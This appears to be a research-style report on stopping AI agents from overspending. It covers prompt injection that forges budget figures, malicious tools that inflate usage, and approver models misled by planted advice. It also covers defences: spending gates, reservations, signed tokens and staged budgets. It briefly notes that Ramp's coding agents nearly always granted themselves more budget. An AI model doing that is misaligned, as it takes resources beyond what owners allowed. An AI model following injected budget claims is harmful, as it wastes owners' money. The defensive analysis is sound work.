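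In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks, the kind a budget jailbreak would mostly use, also still succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red but on 3.77% of indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports scores of 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. Both articles are second-hand reports of a company's own tests, and results depend heavily on the test, as the 3.77% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

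Attackers succeed far more often when they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts raised the figure to 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200. The setting therefore matters about as much as the choice of model. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a small experiment with 20 scenarios, in which GPT-4o-mini followed instructions planted in the first tool result 12 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, partly because it called fewer tools. An owner who switches models may therefore make the limit easier or harder to break, even if the budget stays the same.

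The best published result is for Opus 5 in a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That result includes extra safeguards, and without them The Space Lab puts the success rate at 3.70%. One safeguard is a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run, so part of the improvement comes from outside the model. Even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

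Defences against prompt injection may well fail, because attackers adapt. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to create attacks, while researchers still tested defences mainly on handwritten ones. More training isn't a sure remedy either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

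The benchmarks also mostly measure whether a model obeys a planted instruction, and a false balance or price need not contain one. A model that resists planted instructions might also resist false figures, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Even a very low rate of successful attacks doesn't cap how much an agent can overspend. If a thousand agents read the same poisoned page and each has a 0.2% chance of accepting it, two will accept it on average, and a limit they track themselves doesn't determine when those two stop spending. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* quotes Cisco's researchers, who tested 15 models with direct attacks spread over several turns and reached a similar conclusion: "the security perimeter has to move outside the model".

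### Checking the count against a trusted source

Instead of relying on its own tally, an agent could call a tool that returns the harness's record of its spending, which web pages can't alter. This would correct much of the error in the worked example. After 40 calls, the record would show $20 spent, while the agent's tally shows $3.20.

The record also has to include the budget, or an agent that believes it has $40 will continue to 80 calls. The agent can also overspend between checks. With a complete record and a check after every 25 calls, it would find that it had spent $12.50 after call 25 and $25 after call 50, so it would stop $5 over budget. That is a large improvement on $250, and it may be all an owner needs against accidental errors.

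Even if an agent can look up how much it has spent, it has to decide to do so, and an attacker who convinces it that it has no limit removes its reason to check. If it does check, the result appears in the same context as the forged figure, and the model has to act on the right one. It may fail to do so even if it recognises the forgery. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents can often identify an injection when asked about it, yet still act on it while using their tools.

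In Ying and colleagues' defence, a second model, not the agent, decides whether each proposed tool call goes ahead. This model doesn't see the raw web pages or documents the agent has read. It checks that the tool suits the agent's role, the call serves the user's request, and the details match what the user specified. In their tests, this cut the success rate of attacks to 0.65% and lowered task performance by only 1.45% on average.

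A reviewer that checks the agent's calls would probably miss a budget jailbreak. If a research agent has money for 40 searches, its 41st search uses the right tool for the right purpose with the right details. The only problem is that the money has run out, and the reviewer can notice that only if it has a reliable count. Once the reviewer has that count and the power to refuse calls, the agent is no longer keeping its own limit.

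### Advisory budgets and orderly finishes

Budget figures in the context can't stop the agent, but they are still worth keeping because they help it plan. Suppose an agent with a hard cap of 40 calls is writing a report. If it knows about the cap, it can stop researching after 35 calls and use the last five to write. If it believes it has 500 calls, it may still be collecting material when the gate blocks the 41st, and its owner will have paid $20 for no report.

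MITRE makes a similar case for keeping checks in client software even when the server repeats them. The client's checks tell users what the server will accept, and they can help reveal attacks, because input that the client should have blocked may be a sign of tampering. By the same logic, an agent that requests paid work after its displayed budget has run out may be working from a false count. This would be a weak signal with current agents, since many of them also overrun accurate budgets.

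An advisory budget figure can also raise spending, as the Budget Tracker did. If the figure is forged, the agent may keep working past its true limit unless something else blocks its calls.

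## How a limit outside the agent is enforced

A spending gate is software that every paid call must pass through before reaching the provider or seller. It applies the same stopping rule an agent would apply to itself, but it reads the budget, prices and spending record from places the agent can't write to.

The gate also has to hold the credentials for the paid calls, because an agent that finds a working key in a local file, as Improvado's did, can spend money without going through it.

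### One call through the gate

A strict gate handles each call in six steps:

1. Read the model or tool name and the parameters from the request itself, and find out which run to charge.
2. Look up the price in a table that the agent can't edit, and work out the most that the call could cost.
3. Reserve that amount from the run's balance.
4. Refuse the call if the reservation would make the balance negative.
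5. Make the call, with its output limited to the length assumed in step 2.
6. Replace the reservation with the cost calculated from the provider's reported usage, and release the rest.

Steps 3 and 4 have to be a single operation, or two calls arriving together could both count on the same money. At any moment, a new call can draw on this amount:

```
available = limit − settled spending − open reservations
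```

For example, a run might have spent $19.70 of its $20 limit. Its next call sends 40,000 tokens and may return up to 8,000, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The gate reserves $0.12 for the input and $0.12 for the longest possible output, which leaves $0.06 available. If the model returns only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.15, the gate releases the other $0.09, and the run has $0.15 left. The gate would refuse the same call a second time because it could cost $0.24, even though it would probably cost $0.15 again.

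SatGate says its gateway prices each call by the tool name and parameters it receives, so the price doesn't change if the agent is mistaken about what the call does.

Working out which run to charge for a call can be harder than working out the call's price. Microsoft, which built a spending gate called TokenOps, points out that most gateways keep a budget for each key, team or user, while a single run may use several keys, providers and processes. TokenOps gives each run an identifier and charges every call that carries it to the same budget. The harness should assign the identifier, because an agent that could choose its own could start a new budget whenever the old one ran out.

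### Checking before the call or after it

Many spending limits leave out the reservation. They add each call's cost to a total after the call finishes and refuse new calls once the total reaches the limit, so the call that crosses the limit always goes through.

Khan compared five existing ways to limit an agent with his own Rust budgeting library, which reserves money before each call. In a retry loop on Claude Sonnet 4 with a two-cent cap, all five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, and his library never did. Three of the five limited steps or turns rather than money, so their failure mostly confirms that a step limit isn't a spending limit. The other two, a cost-tracking callback and LiteLLM's proxy budgets, counted dollars, but only after each call. In a similar test on other models, with a cap of about half a cent, spending under step limits reached 1,395% of the cap.

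The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the models' random variation, so 30 out of 30 provides little more evidence than one run. His 160 runs at several levels of randomness are better evidence. In those, the library never exceeded its cap or refused a call it should have allowed. Khan designed both the library and the tests, but the result is as expected from the arithmetic.

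Reserving money keeps an agent under its cap only if the cost estimate is high enough. A simulated Python version of Khan's method used a rougher estimate and spent 168% of the cap with one provider and 153% with another. His library avoids this by estimating tokens from the length of the request and, for Anthropic's models, doubling the result. Khan puts the typical reservation at four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of reservations far above the actual cost pulled up the mean. Counting the tokens exactly first brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

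The gate releases the unused part of each reservation after the call, so an agent making one call at a time can spend nearly all its budget. If calls cost $0.10 and the gate reserves $0.50 for each, the agent can use all but the last $0.40 of a $20 budget. Agents working in parallel are more constrained, because the same budget covers only 40 calls in progress at once instead of 200. In a live test, Khan connected his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave the system 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The system served 22 tasks, refused 18, and spent 4.04 cents, leaving nearly a fifth of the budget unused.

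Hidden reasoning can push a call's cost above the upper bound. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and providers bill for it. Khan says the caller's output limit doesn't cover this text on models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1. In the example above, the gate reserved $0.12 for 8,000 output tokens. If the model also wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the output could cost $0.42. For such models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls on reasoning, with the gate as a backup. The bound still holds where the provider's output limit includes reasoning, so an operator has to check what that limit covers.

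The last step of the procedure depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. An operator who doesn't want to rely on those reports can count the full amount of every reservation as the final charge. The run then stays within its limit even if a usage report is missing or too low, as long as the estimates are high enough and prices don't change. But if reservations are four to six times the real cost, a $20 budget pays for only about $3.30 to $5 of work.

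### Changing the limit and losing the ledger

Only the owner or an operator should be able to change the limit, never the agent. When TokenOps halts a run at its cap, the run stays halted until an operator resumes it. Cursor's spending limit was weak because its default settings let ordinary users raise it. The owner has to protect the price table and the run identifiers just as carefully as the limit, because changing either can raise the effective limit.

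A gate also depends on its ledger, the record of what each run has spent and reserved. If the gate can't reach the ledger, it can fail open, letting calls through uncounted, so spending has no limit during the outage. It can instead fail closed, refusing every call, which stops even agents with plenty of money left. SatGate says its gate fails closed. That is the right choice for a security limit, though interruptions to urgent work may cost an owner more than some overspending would.

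When agents run in separate processes, a strict gate slows them down because it has to read the shared ledger over the network before every call. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy instead and updates the shared ledger just after the call. This is faster, but the local copy can be out of date. If ten processes each have a local copy showing $1 left in the budget, and each starts a $1 call, the run ends $9 over budget.

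### Anthropic's session budgets

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a hard cap for agents that run on Anthropic's own platform. Unlike the advisory task budgets, this cap stops the agent. A developer sets it in dollars when creating a session, and the platform adds up the session's usage at public list prices. It counts tokens, web searches at $10 per 1,000, and running time at $0.08 per hour. Because the total ignores discounts, a customer with 25% off every price would be billed only about $15 when a $20 cap stops the session.

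Avilla (2026) says in *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial from July, that only tokens count towards the cap. Anthropic may have added searches and running time later, or the tutorial may be simplified. The tutorial's example suggests that searches already counted, because the session stopped at 12 cents after making ten searches, which cost ten cents at the documented price.

The platform checks spending between model requests and doesn't reserve money for a request in advance. Once the total reaches the cap, the platform sends no new requests but lets any request in progress finish. Anthropic warns that a session with a 50-cent cap can therefore end at 53 cents. Avilla's example had a ten-cent cap, so its overspend factor was 1.2.

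A session can include several agents working in parallel threads under one cap. Each thread may have a request in progress when total spending passes the cap, so the overshoot can reach one request per thread. With eight threads and requests that cost up to $0.40, a $20 session could end just short of $23.20. This hardly matters for a large budget, but an owner with a small budget and many threads should set the cap below the amount they can afford to lose.

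A session that reaches its cap pauses and keeps its files and history. It accepts the results of tool calls the agent has already made but rejects new messages from the user. If the developer sets a higher cap, the session resumes automatically. In Avilla's example, the agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing when it reached its ten-cent cap. With a new cap of $5, it finished its market report for $1.83, about 18 times the original budget.

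The rules for changing the cap prevent some mistakes and allow others:

- A new cap has to be higher than what the session has already spent. Avilla tried to lower the cap to one cent after the session had spent 12, and the platform rejected the change.
- Only a new session can receive a budget. A developer can remove the cap from a running session but can never put one back, so removal is permanent.
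- Raising or removing the cap restarts paused work with no further confirmation. Whoever can send that update controls the spending, and a developer who gives the agent credentials for it has undone the protection.

Anthropic can also notify a developer's software when a session reaches its cap, so that a supervising program can decide whether to raise the cap.

The platform refuses to create a budgeted session if any of its agents uses a model without a public list price. LiteLLM recorded such calls as free. If an unpriced model turns up later, the session can pause, and changing the cap won't resume it. The developer can continue that session only by removing the budget, which leaves the rest of it without a limit. Starting a new session with a priced model is safer, though the agent may have to repeat some work.

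A session budget covers only one session. Developers can attach it to a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, but each new session gets its own copy of the budget. A deployment that starts a session every hour, each with a $20 budget, can spend $480 a day without any session exceeding its limit. Avilla recommends using session budgets in addition to spending limits on a whole organisation or workspace.

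### The Codex rollout budget

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar but unfinished feature, the rollout budget. The sample configuration in OpenAI's *示例配置* labels it as under development and leaves it off by default. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* says this label means a feature isn't ready for use, and advises "Don't use."

Codex combines a token limit set by the developer with reminders to the model about its budget, by default each time another tenth of the limit is used. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the code behind this. Codex adds up the usage that OpenAI's servers report when each response finishes. When the budget runs out, each thread finishes its current response, and Codex then aborts its later turns as if a user had pressed stop. Codex can therefore exceed the limit by up to one response per thread, similar to Anthropic's session budgets.

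Codex counts tokens, not money, so it needs no price table. But the developer can give input and output tokens different weights, which determine how much each counts against the budget, much as prices would. If the limit is 200,000 and each call sends 50,000 tokens and returns 2,000, then at the default weight of 1 for both, each call uses 52,000 and the fourth call exhausts the budget. With Vaughan's sample weight of 0.1 for input, each call uses 7,000 and the budget lasts for 29 calls. A low input weight can be sensible because input is cheaper than output, but someone could also lower the weight to make the budget last about seven times as long without changing the limit.

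These settings are in a text file in the user's home directory or the project folder. Codex routinely edits files in project folders, so a developer who relies on the budget should exclude the file that holds it from the agent's file permissions. Vaughan (2026) notes in an earlier post that Codex keeps the count in its own process on the user's machine. This avoids delays and network failures, but the count can't cover agents running elsewhere.

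### What goes wrong in agent frameworks

Khan built his library in response to the failures in his catalogue, which lists 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent frameworks and related projects between 2023 and 2026. He had chosen those projects partly for their failures, so he also examined 20 popular projects picked without searching for budget problems, and found relevant reports in 12 of them. Only one person classified those reports, and a report in an issue tracker doesn't show how many of the project's users had the problem.

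Khan sorts all 110 of his entries, including feature requests and acknowledged gaps, into eight groups:

| Group in Khan's catalogue | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 |
| Cost observability | 22 |
| Context amplification | 13 |
| Storage amplification | 13 |
| Budget primitive missing | 12 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 |
| Provider options silently dropped | 6 |
| Multimodal cost amplification | 6 |

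These are the paper's own names. Vaughan's earlier post discusses the same 63 incidents but uses labels such as "checkpoint amnesia" and "metric lag", which aren't among the names of Khan's eight groups.

Twelve entries concern frameworks with a missing or faulty "budget primitive", a built-in way to cap spending. A hard cap would have limited the damage in the other groups too, but it would not have fixed the cause. An agent stuck in a retry loop under a $20 cap still wastes $20. Even a rough cap would have made some of the losses much smaller. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

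Khan observes that developers often fixed these faults within days, but that in every case at least one user had already paid for the overspending. His method almost guaranteed the second finding, because he searched for reports of overspending and so would have missed frameworks whose caps worked.

### Several agents drawing on one budget

The 11 delegation entries involve a race condition, a fault that can defeat a limit even when every price and balance is correct. A main agent starts several sub-agents at once, and all of them draw on one balance. Each sub-agent checks the balance before the others have recorded their spending, finds enough money and makes its call, so they all count on the same money.

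Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the program estimated 31.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
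| Separate equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock, a standard programming device, makes the sub-agents check the balance and reserve from it one at a time. Without it, all three saw a balance of 60, and together they spent 69. The overspend was only 15%, but it grows with the number of sub-agents, and thirty making the same check at the same moment would have spent 690.

The safe arrangements can also block calls that the budget could cover. With a lock, the program reserved an estimated 31 units for each call and so allowed only one at a time, although the budget could have covered both calls, which cost 46 together. If the second sub-agent had waited for the first to finish, 37 units would have been left, enough for it to go ahead. Equal shares of a budget of 60 came to 20 each, less than the estimate for one call, so no sub-agent could do anything.

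Khan's library, written in Rust, prevents the race by making each budget a value that only one part of the program can hold at a time. When the main agent hands over part of its budget, it no longer has that part, and no sub-agent can copy its own share. If a programmer writes the faulty version by mistake, it won't compile into a working program. Khan tried three versions of the fault, and none of them compiled.

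This protects against programmers' mistakes but does not make the limit stricter. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. With several agents, a correctly locked counter did equally well. The library would have helped few of the users in Khan's catalogue, because most of the frameworks there are in Python and none is in Rust. For most developers, the lesson is to put the check and the reservation inside one lock.

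A lock in one process doesn't help agents in other processes. Microsoft found this in TokenOps when a research agent and a summarising agent ran separately under a $2 cap for the whole run. Each kept its own count, starting at zero, so together they could have spent $4. The software had passed every test despite this flaw. Microsoft moved the count into a shared ledger, so the summarising agent now starts with whatever the research agent didn't spend. Docker's *Budget* describes the same idea for a single run, where every agent's spending counts toward one ceiling. A run has no ceiling unless its owner sets one.

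The alternative to a shared balance is to divide the budget in advance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a rule it calls a conservation law, under which the budgets a main agent gives its sub-agents can't add up to more than its own. If a sub-agent delegates again, the same rule applies to its share. The paper suggests holding back 10% to 15% of the total for unexpected costs and returning a finished agent's unused budget to a common pool. An attacker who persuades a main agent to start more sub-agents then doesn't increase the total budget, because each new sub-agent's share comes out of the same total.

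Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics with three agents, which searched for information, analysed it and wrote a report. They report no violations, but in one trial an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Their result therefore shows only that the shares never added up to more than the total budget, since an agent could still exceed its own share. If all three agents had overrun by the same proportion, the run would have used 1.4 times its total budget.

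"Agent Contracts" explains that a call's token count is available only when the call returns, so software can stop the next call but not the one that crosses the limit. Khan's reservations avoid most of this problem by assuming, before each call, that it will cost as much as it could. The two approaches can work together. When Khan ran Agent Contracts with a check before every call, it never exceeded a two-cent cap, and neither did his own library or a Python counter with a lock.

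### Limits signed into a token

SatGate protects the cap with a macaroon, a kind of access token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature that depends on all of them. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can work out the key from the code.

The server that issues the token starts with a secret key. Each caveat then uses the previous signature as its key:

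```
signature 0 = HMAC(secret key, token identifier)
signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "spend at most $20")
signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "search tool only")
```

The finished token contains the identifier, the two caveats and signature 2, but not the earlier signatures. Its holder can add a third caveat, because calculating the next signature takes only signature 2 and the new text. To remove "search tool only", the holder would need signature 1, which signature 2 doesn't reveal. When the holder sends the token with a request, the server recalculates the chain of signatures from its secret key and checks the request against every caveat. Adding "spend at most $500" doesn't raise the limit, because the $20 caveat still applies.

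An agent can therefore give a sub-agent a more restricted token without contacting the server. The agent must keep its own token secret, because a sub-agent that obtained it could use it instead of the restricted one.

According to SatGate's post, an agent's credential still enforces a $20 budget even if someone has convinced the agent that its money is unlimited. This is right about the cap, because nothing the agent reads can change the limit signed into the credential, and the agent can't produce a valid credential with a higher limit.

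But the signature doesn't track spending. A macaroon's text stays the same however often the agent uses it, so a server that checked only the signature and the caveats would accept the same $20 token for a thousand $1 calls. One passage in SatGate's post describes the remaining budget as part of the token, but spending has to be tracked in SatGate's own budget store. A later passage says that SatGate checks spending against this store before each call and refuses the call if the store doesn't respond.

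The signatures don't stop sub-agents' budgets from adding up to more than their parent's either. An agent with a $100 token could create ten tokens with a $50 limit each, and all ten would have valid signatures even though they allow $500 in total. SatGate says it subtracts each child's budget from the parent's, so that five children with $20 each use up a $100 allocation. This is the same rule as in Agent Contracts, and it too requires a ledger that covers the whole family of tokens.

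Once a ledger exists, the signature adds less security than SatGate's emphasis on cryptography suggests. The ledger could store the cap next to the running total, and an agent with an ordinary random token couldn't change either number. Macaroons are more useful when agents need to pass on restricted permissions without asking the server each time, or when several gateways need to read the same restrictions.

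### Signed payment mandates

Purchases can carry signed limits as well. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for agents that buy things on a user's behalf. AP2 records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. A user who is present signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later without supervision signs an intent mandate, which can include conditions such as a maximum price. Others involved in the payment can check the signature, so an agent's false belief doesn't raise the amount the user has authorised.

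A cart is easier to budget for than model calls. Its price is fixed, so nobody has to estimate the cost in advance or settle a difference afterwards. An intent mandate that allowed several purchases under one total would be more like a macaroon with a spending cap, because somebody would have to keep a running total of the purchases.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports a red-team test (a deliberate attempt to find weaknesses) of a shopping agent built with AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompt injection changed how the agent ranked products and led it to reveal sensitive user data. An attacker can change the ranking without forging a signature, because the agent recommends products before the user signs anything. The user may then sign a valid mandate for a more expensive product than they needed, and the purchase will pass every check on its price.

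## What attackers can still do against an outside limit

A hard cap of $20 limits the loss from a run to about $20, but an attacker can still waste the whole amount or persuade whoever controls the cap to raise it. If an owner has many agents, the attacker can also take a little from each. The cap has no effect on money the agent can spend without passing through the gate.

### Waste up to the cap

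Amplification still works under a hard cap because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its budget. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra text one malicious tool could make an agent write. They connected the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The tool had the agent call it several times and write a long passage with each call before it returned the correct result.

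They tried this on six models with 464 simple tasks from two tests of tool use, ToolBench and BFCL. These are the two largest increases in the model's output, and the results for the model that wrote the most:

| Model and test | Normal output tokens per task | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Mistral Large, ToolBench | 127 | 61,354 | 483 |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
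| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

The 658 is a ratio of output tokens, although the paper's abstract presents it as an increase in cost. It is so high mainly because Mistral Large normally writes very little on these tasks. Seed-32B wrote more than Mistral Large under attack but has the lowest ratio in the study. At $15 per million, 57,255 output tokens cost about 86 cents, so a $20 budget would cover 23 such tasks, not counting input tokens.

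In 76% to 96% of the attacked runs, the agent went through the long exchange and still answered correctly. Without the attack, the agents answered correctly 84% to 100% of the time. An owner who checks only the answers would therefore see little wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then added limits on tokens and tool calls per session. These capped the cost, but the attack still succeeded against most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. All the tests ran in a simulator with prepared tool results, so the numbers may differ for agents in real use.

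In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the victim is instead a company that sells online software by subscription and pays for the agent that comes with it, and the attacker is one of its customers. The customer connects a tool that reports the status of a background process, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, and asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished. The tool's reports are true, but new changes keep arriving on a busy system, so the process may never finish, and the agent keeps checking after it has done the job it was given.

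In one example, an agent that had to create a chat channel and post a message made 5 tool calls on a quiet system and 42 on a busy one, 8.4 times as many. Across five sets of business tasks and four models, the average increase (geometric mean) was 10.3-fold, ranging from 4.1-fold for Claude Sonnet 5 to 19.3-fold for Qwen3.8-27B. The largest single increase was 93.9-fold, for requests that Sonnet 5 made to simulated apps. For several of the task sets, Yu and colleagues used the largest count they had recorded under attack, so the averages are probably high.

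The ratios also depend heavily on where the researchers set their limits. On the channel task, Qwen made 40 calls when its limit was 40 rounds and 200 calls when the limit was 200. It normally needed 5, so the ratio was 8 in one test and 40 in the other. The extra calls may also raise costs by less than the increase in calls. In a comparison on two tasks, total tokens rose by a median of 8.7 times, but only by 1.6 times on an estimate that counted repeated context once.

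A fixed definition of "finished" removes much of this waste. In one control experiment, the status tool checked only the changes that existed when the agent first asked. The agent then stopped by itself after a median of 22 calls, whereas it reached its 40-round limit when later changes also counted. A company could save more tokens by having ordinary software wait and call the model again only when the process is done, because a program's status checks use none.

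Whether the owner still gets a result when a cap stops the run depends on when the waste occurs. The agents in *OverServe* finished their real task first, so a cap would only have cut off the useless checking. The tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* returned its result only at the end, so if the cap stops the run before then, the owner has paid up to the limit and has no answer.

### Limits that renew on progress

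An owner can reduce this loss by releasing the budget in stages as the agent completes parts of the work. Zhang and colleagues, who studied tools that pad their results to make every later call more expensive, tested a version of staged release.

In a first test, researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against four checks that the harness makes before it sends a tool result back to the model. The checks limit the size of the context, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The researchers set the checks at three levels of strictness, and the checks ended every attack. This is a fairly easy test, though, because a recorded attack can't react to the defence.

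Avoiding interruptions to legitimate work was harder. At its middle setting, the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 workflows in a set of legitimate tasks with 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that accounted for context growth. The new rule interrupted none of the workflows, but the fixed cost limit of $0.10 then stopped 7.

So they made the cost limit renewable. A run started with $0.10, and the harness raised the limit to $0.13 after 7 of 10 milestones and to $0.16 after all 10. Only the harness could confirm a milestone, and claims of progress from the model or its tools counted for nothing. The researchers ran 24 workflows under each type of limit, using the model Mistral Small 4:

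| | Fixed limit of $0.10 | Limit renewed up to $0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows completed correctly | 13 | 22 |
| Workflows the limit cut short | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per run | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

This experiment had no attacker, and the other three checks were switched off. It also did not test a fixed limit of $0.16, which might have let just as many workflows finish. The gain from 13 to 22 therefore shows that the runs needed slightly more money, but it is little evidence of whether tying that money to progress helps. Small differences in cost seem to have decided many of the outcomes. Under the fixed limit, 4 of 12 workflows succeeded when the fixed-limit run came first and 9 of 12 when it came second, probably because text cached by the first run made the second cheaper.

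Renewal should help most when an attacker stops the work from advancing. Suppose an owner divides a $20 job into four stages and releases $5 for each stage after software has confirmed the previous one. A malicious tool that stalls the agent in the second stage can waste $5, whereas under a single $20 cap it could waste the remaining $15.

Releasing the budget in stages depends on milestones that software can check. Zhang and colleagues had exact answers to compare with, which are rarely available in real jobs. A harness can count the records an agent has processed or run the tests for a piece of code, but it can't easily tell whether a research report is half finished. If the agent can fake a milestone, such as the existence of a file, a deceived agent may unlock the next stage without doing the work.

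Owners can't rely on the tools themselves to limit spending. Zhang and colleagues searched the code in 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software for safeguards, and found signs of one in only 71, or 1.9%. Of those, 67 had one of the four kinds of check, and none had all four. The scan is weaker evidence of how many agents run without a limit, because it covered the tool side of the connection, and the researchers argue that the limit belongs in the harness.

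### Deceiving whoever grants a top-up

Legitimate jobs sometimes need more than their budget, so most owners will want a way to raise a cap. The person or program that approves increases then becomes a target. If the gate ignores what the agent believes about its budget, a false belief there does no harm, but an attacker who convinces the approver of the same thing can get the real limit raised.

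Ramp tested models as budget controllers after finding that its coding agents nearly always gave themselves more budget. When an agent reached its limit of 50,000 tokens, it froze, and a separate controller model decided whether it could continue. The controller received the task, the number of tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands the agent had run, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress.

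Ramp selected 100 such cases, half of which would succeed with more budget. Approving more budget earned one point if the run then succeeded and nothing if it failed, while denying it always earned half a point. The controller should therefore have approved whenever its estimated chance of success was above 50%. Always approving or always denying would have been right 50% of the time.

Ramp then added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was correct in one condition and wrong in another. The table gives the share of right decisions:

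| Controller | No advice | Wrong advice | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

Five of the six models mostly did what the colleague recommended. GPT-5.4 Mini followed wrong advice in 94 out of 100 cases. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped a little, but accuracy stayed well below 50%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose accuracy differed by only 12 points between the two conditions.

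Without advice, the controllers were hard to mislead but not very accurate. With 100 cases, scores between 49% and 56% could come from guessing, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly got something useful from the evidence. Ramp's accuracy figures imply that all six models approved between 53% and 59% of the requests, although Ramp writes that the other four approved almost every one.

Giving the controllers the true odds for each task had an even stronger effect than advice. When Ramp did this, all six decided correctly every time. They could do the arithmetic but lacked a good estimate of each task's chance of success. A general success rate of "about half" barely helped, which makes sense because approving and denying are worth the same at even odds.

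Ramp didn't test false probabilities, but models that act on the correct probability in every case would probably act on a forged one too. An attacker who can write "92% likely to succeed" into the approver's evidence may be more successful than one who can only offer an opinion.

The experiment differs from an attack in two ways. The experimenters put the advice in the controller's prompt, which a model has more reason to trust than a web page. The wrong advice could also recommend either decision, whereas an attacker who wants overspending needs only approvals. Ramp doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of wrong advice.

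Even so, the results suggest which evidence an approver should get. Useful evidence comes from the harness and is hard for outsiders to write:

- the original task and budget, from the owner's own configuration
- actual spending, from the gate's ledger
- the results of tests that the harness ran itself
- the share of similar past runs that succeeded after reaching the same point

That last figure is the closest a real system can get to Ramp's true probabilities. A harness could calculate it from its logs, which the agent must not be able to edit.

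The approver shouldn't see the agent's account of its progress, unverified recommendations, raw web pages, tool results, or any balance or probability the agent calculated. Ramp's snapshot left out the coding agent's opinion, but a list of changed files and commands can still contain text from an outsider, for example in a file name. The harness can reduce this risk by passing on counts and test results instead of free text.

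People who approve top-ups need the same protection. When an agent asks its owner for "another $10 to finish the last section", the owner has only the agent's word that one section is left.

Since any approver can make mistakes, the top-ups need a cap as well. If a $20 run can receive at most two top-ups of $10, the loss cannot exceed $40, however persuasive the evidence is. Any further spending should require someone to look at the work itself.

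### Spreading the spending

A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. If an attacker makes 50 agents waste $10 each, the owner loses $500, though every agent stays under its $20 cap. The attack SatGate calls "budget envelope spreading" works this way, and the one it calls "slow drain" does the same over time.

Zhang and colleagues recorded this drain in a live test. Their four checks stopped each of five attack sessions at its second turn, but by then each session had cost about a third of a cent. They calculated that sessions arriving at the same rate would cost $10 after about 24 hours. The total would keep growing for as long as the attacker could start new sessions, because each one begins with a fresh allowance.

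The remedy is to count each charge against several limits. A single call might count towards the budget of its run, its user's daily budget and the company's monthly budget, and the gate would refuse it if any had run out. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a hierarchy, in which the tightest limit applies. Users and developers can lower the limit they inherit but never raise it.

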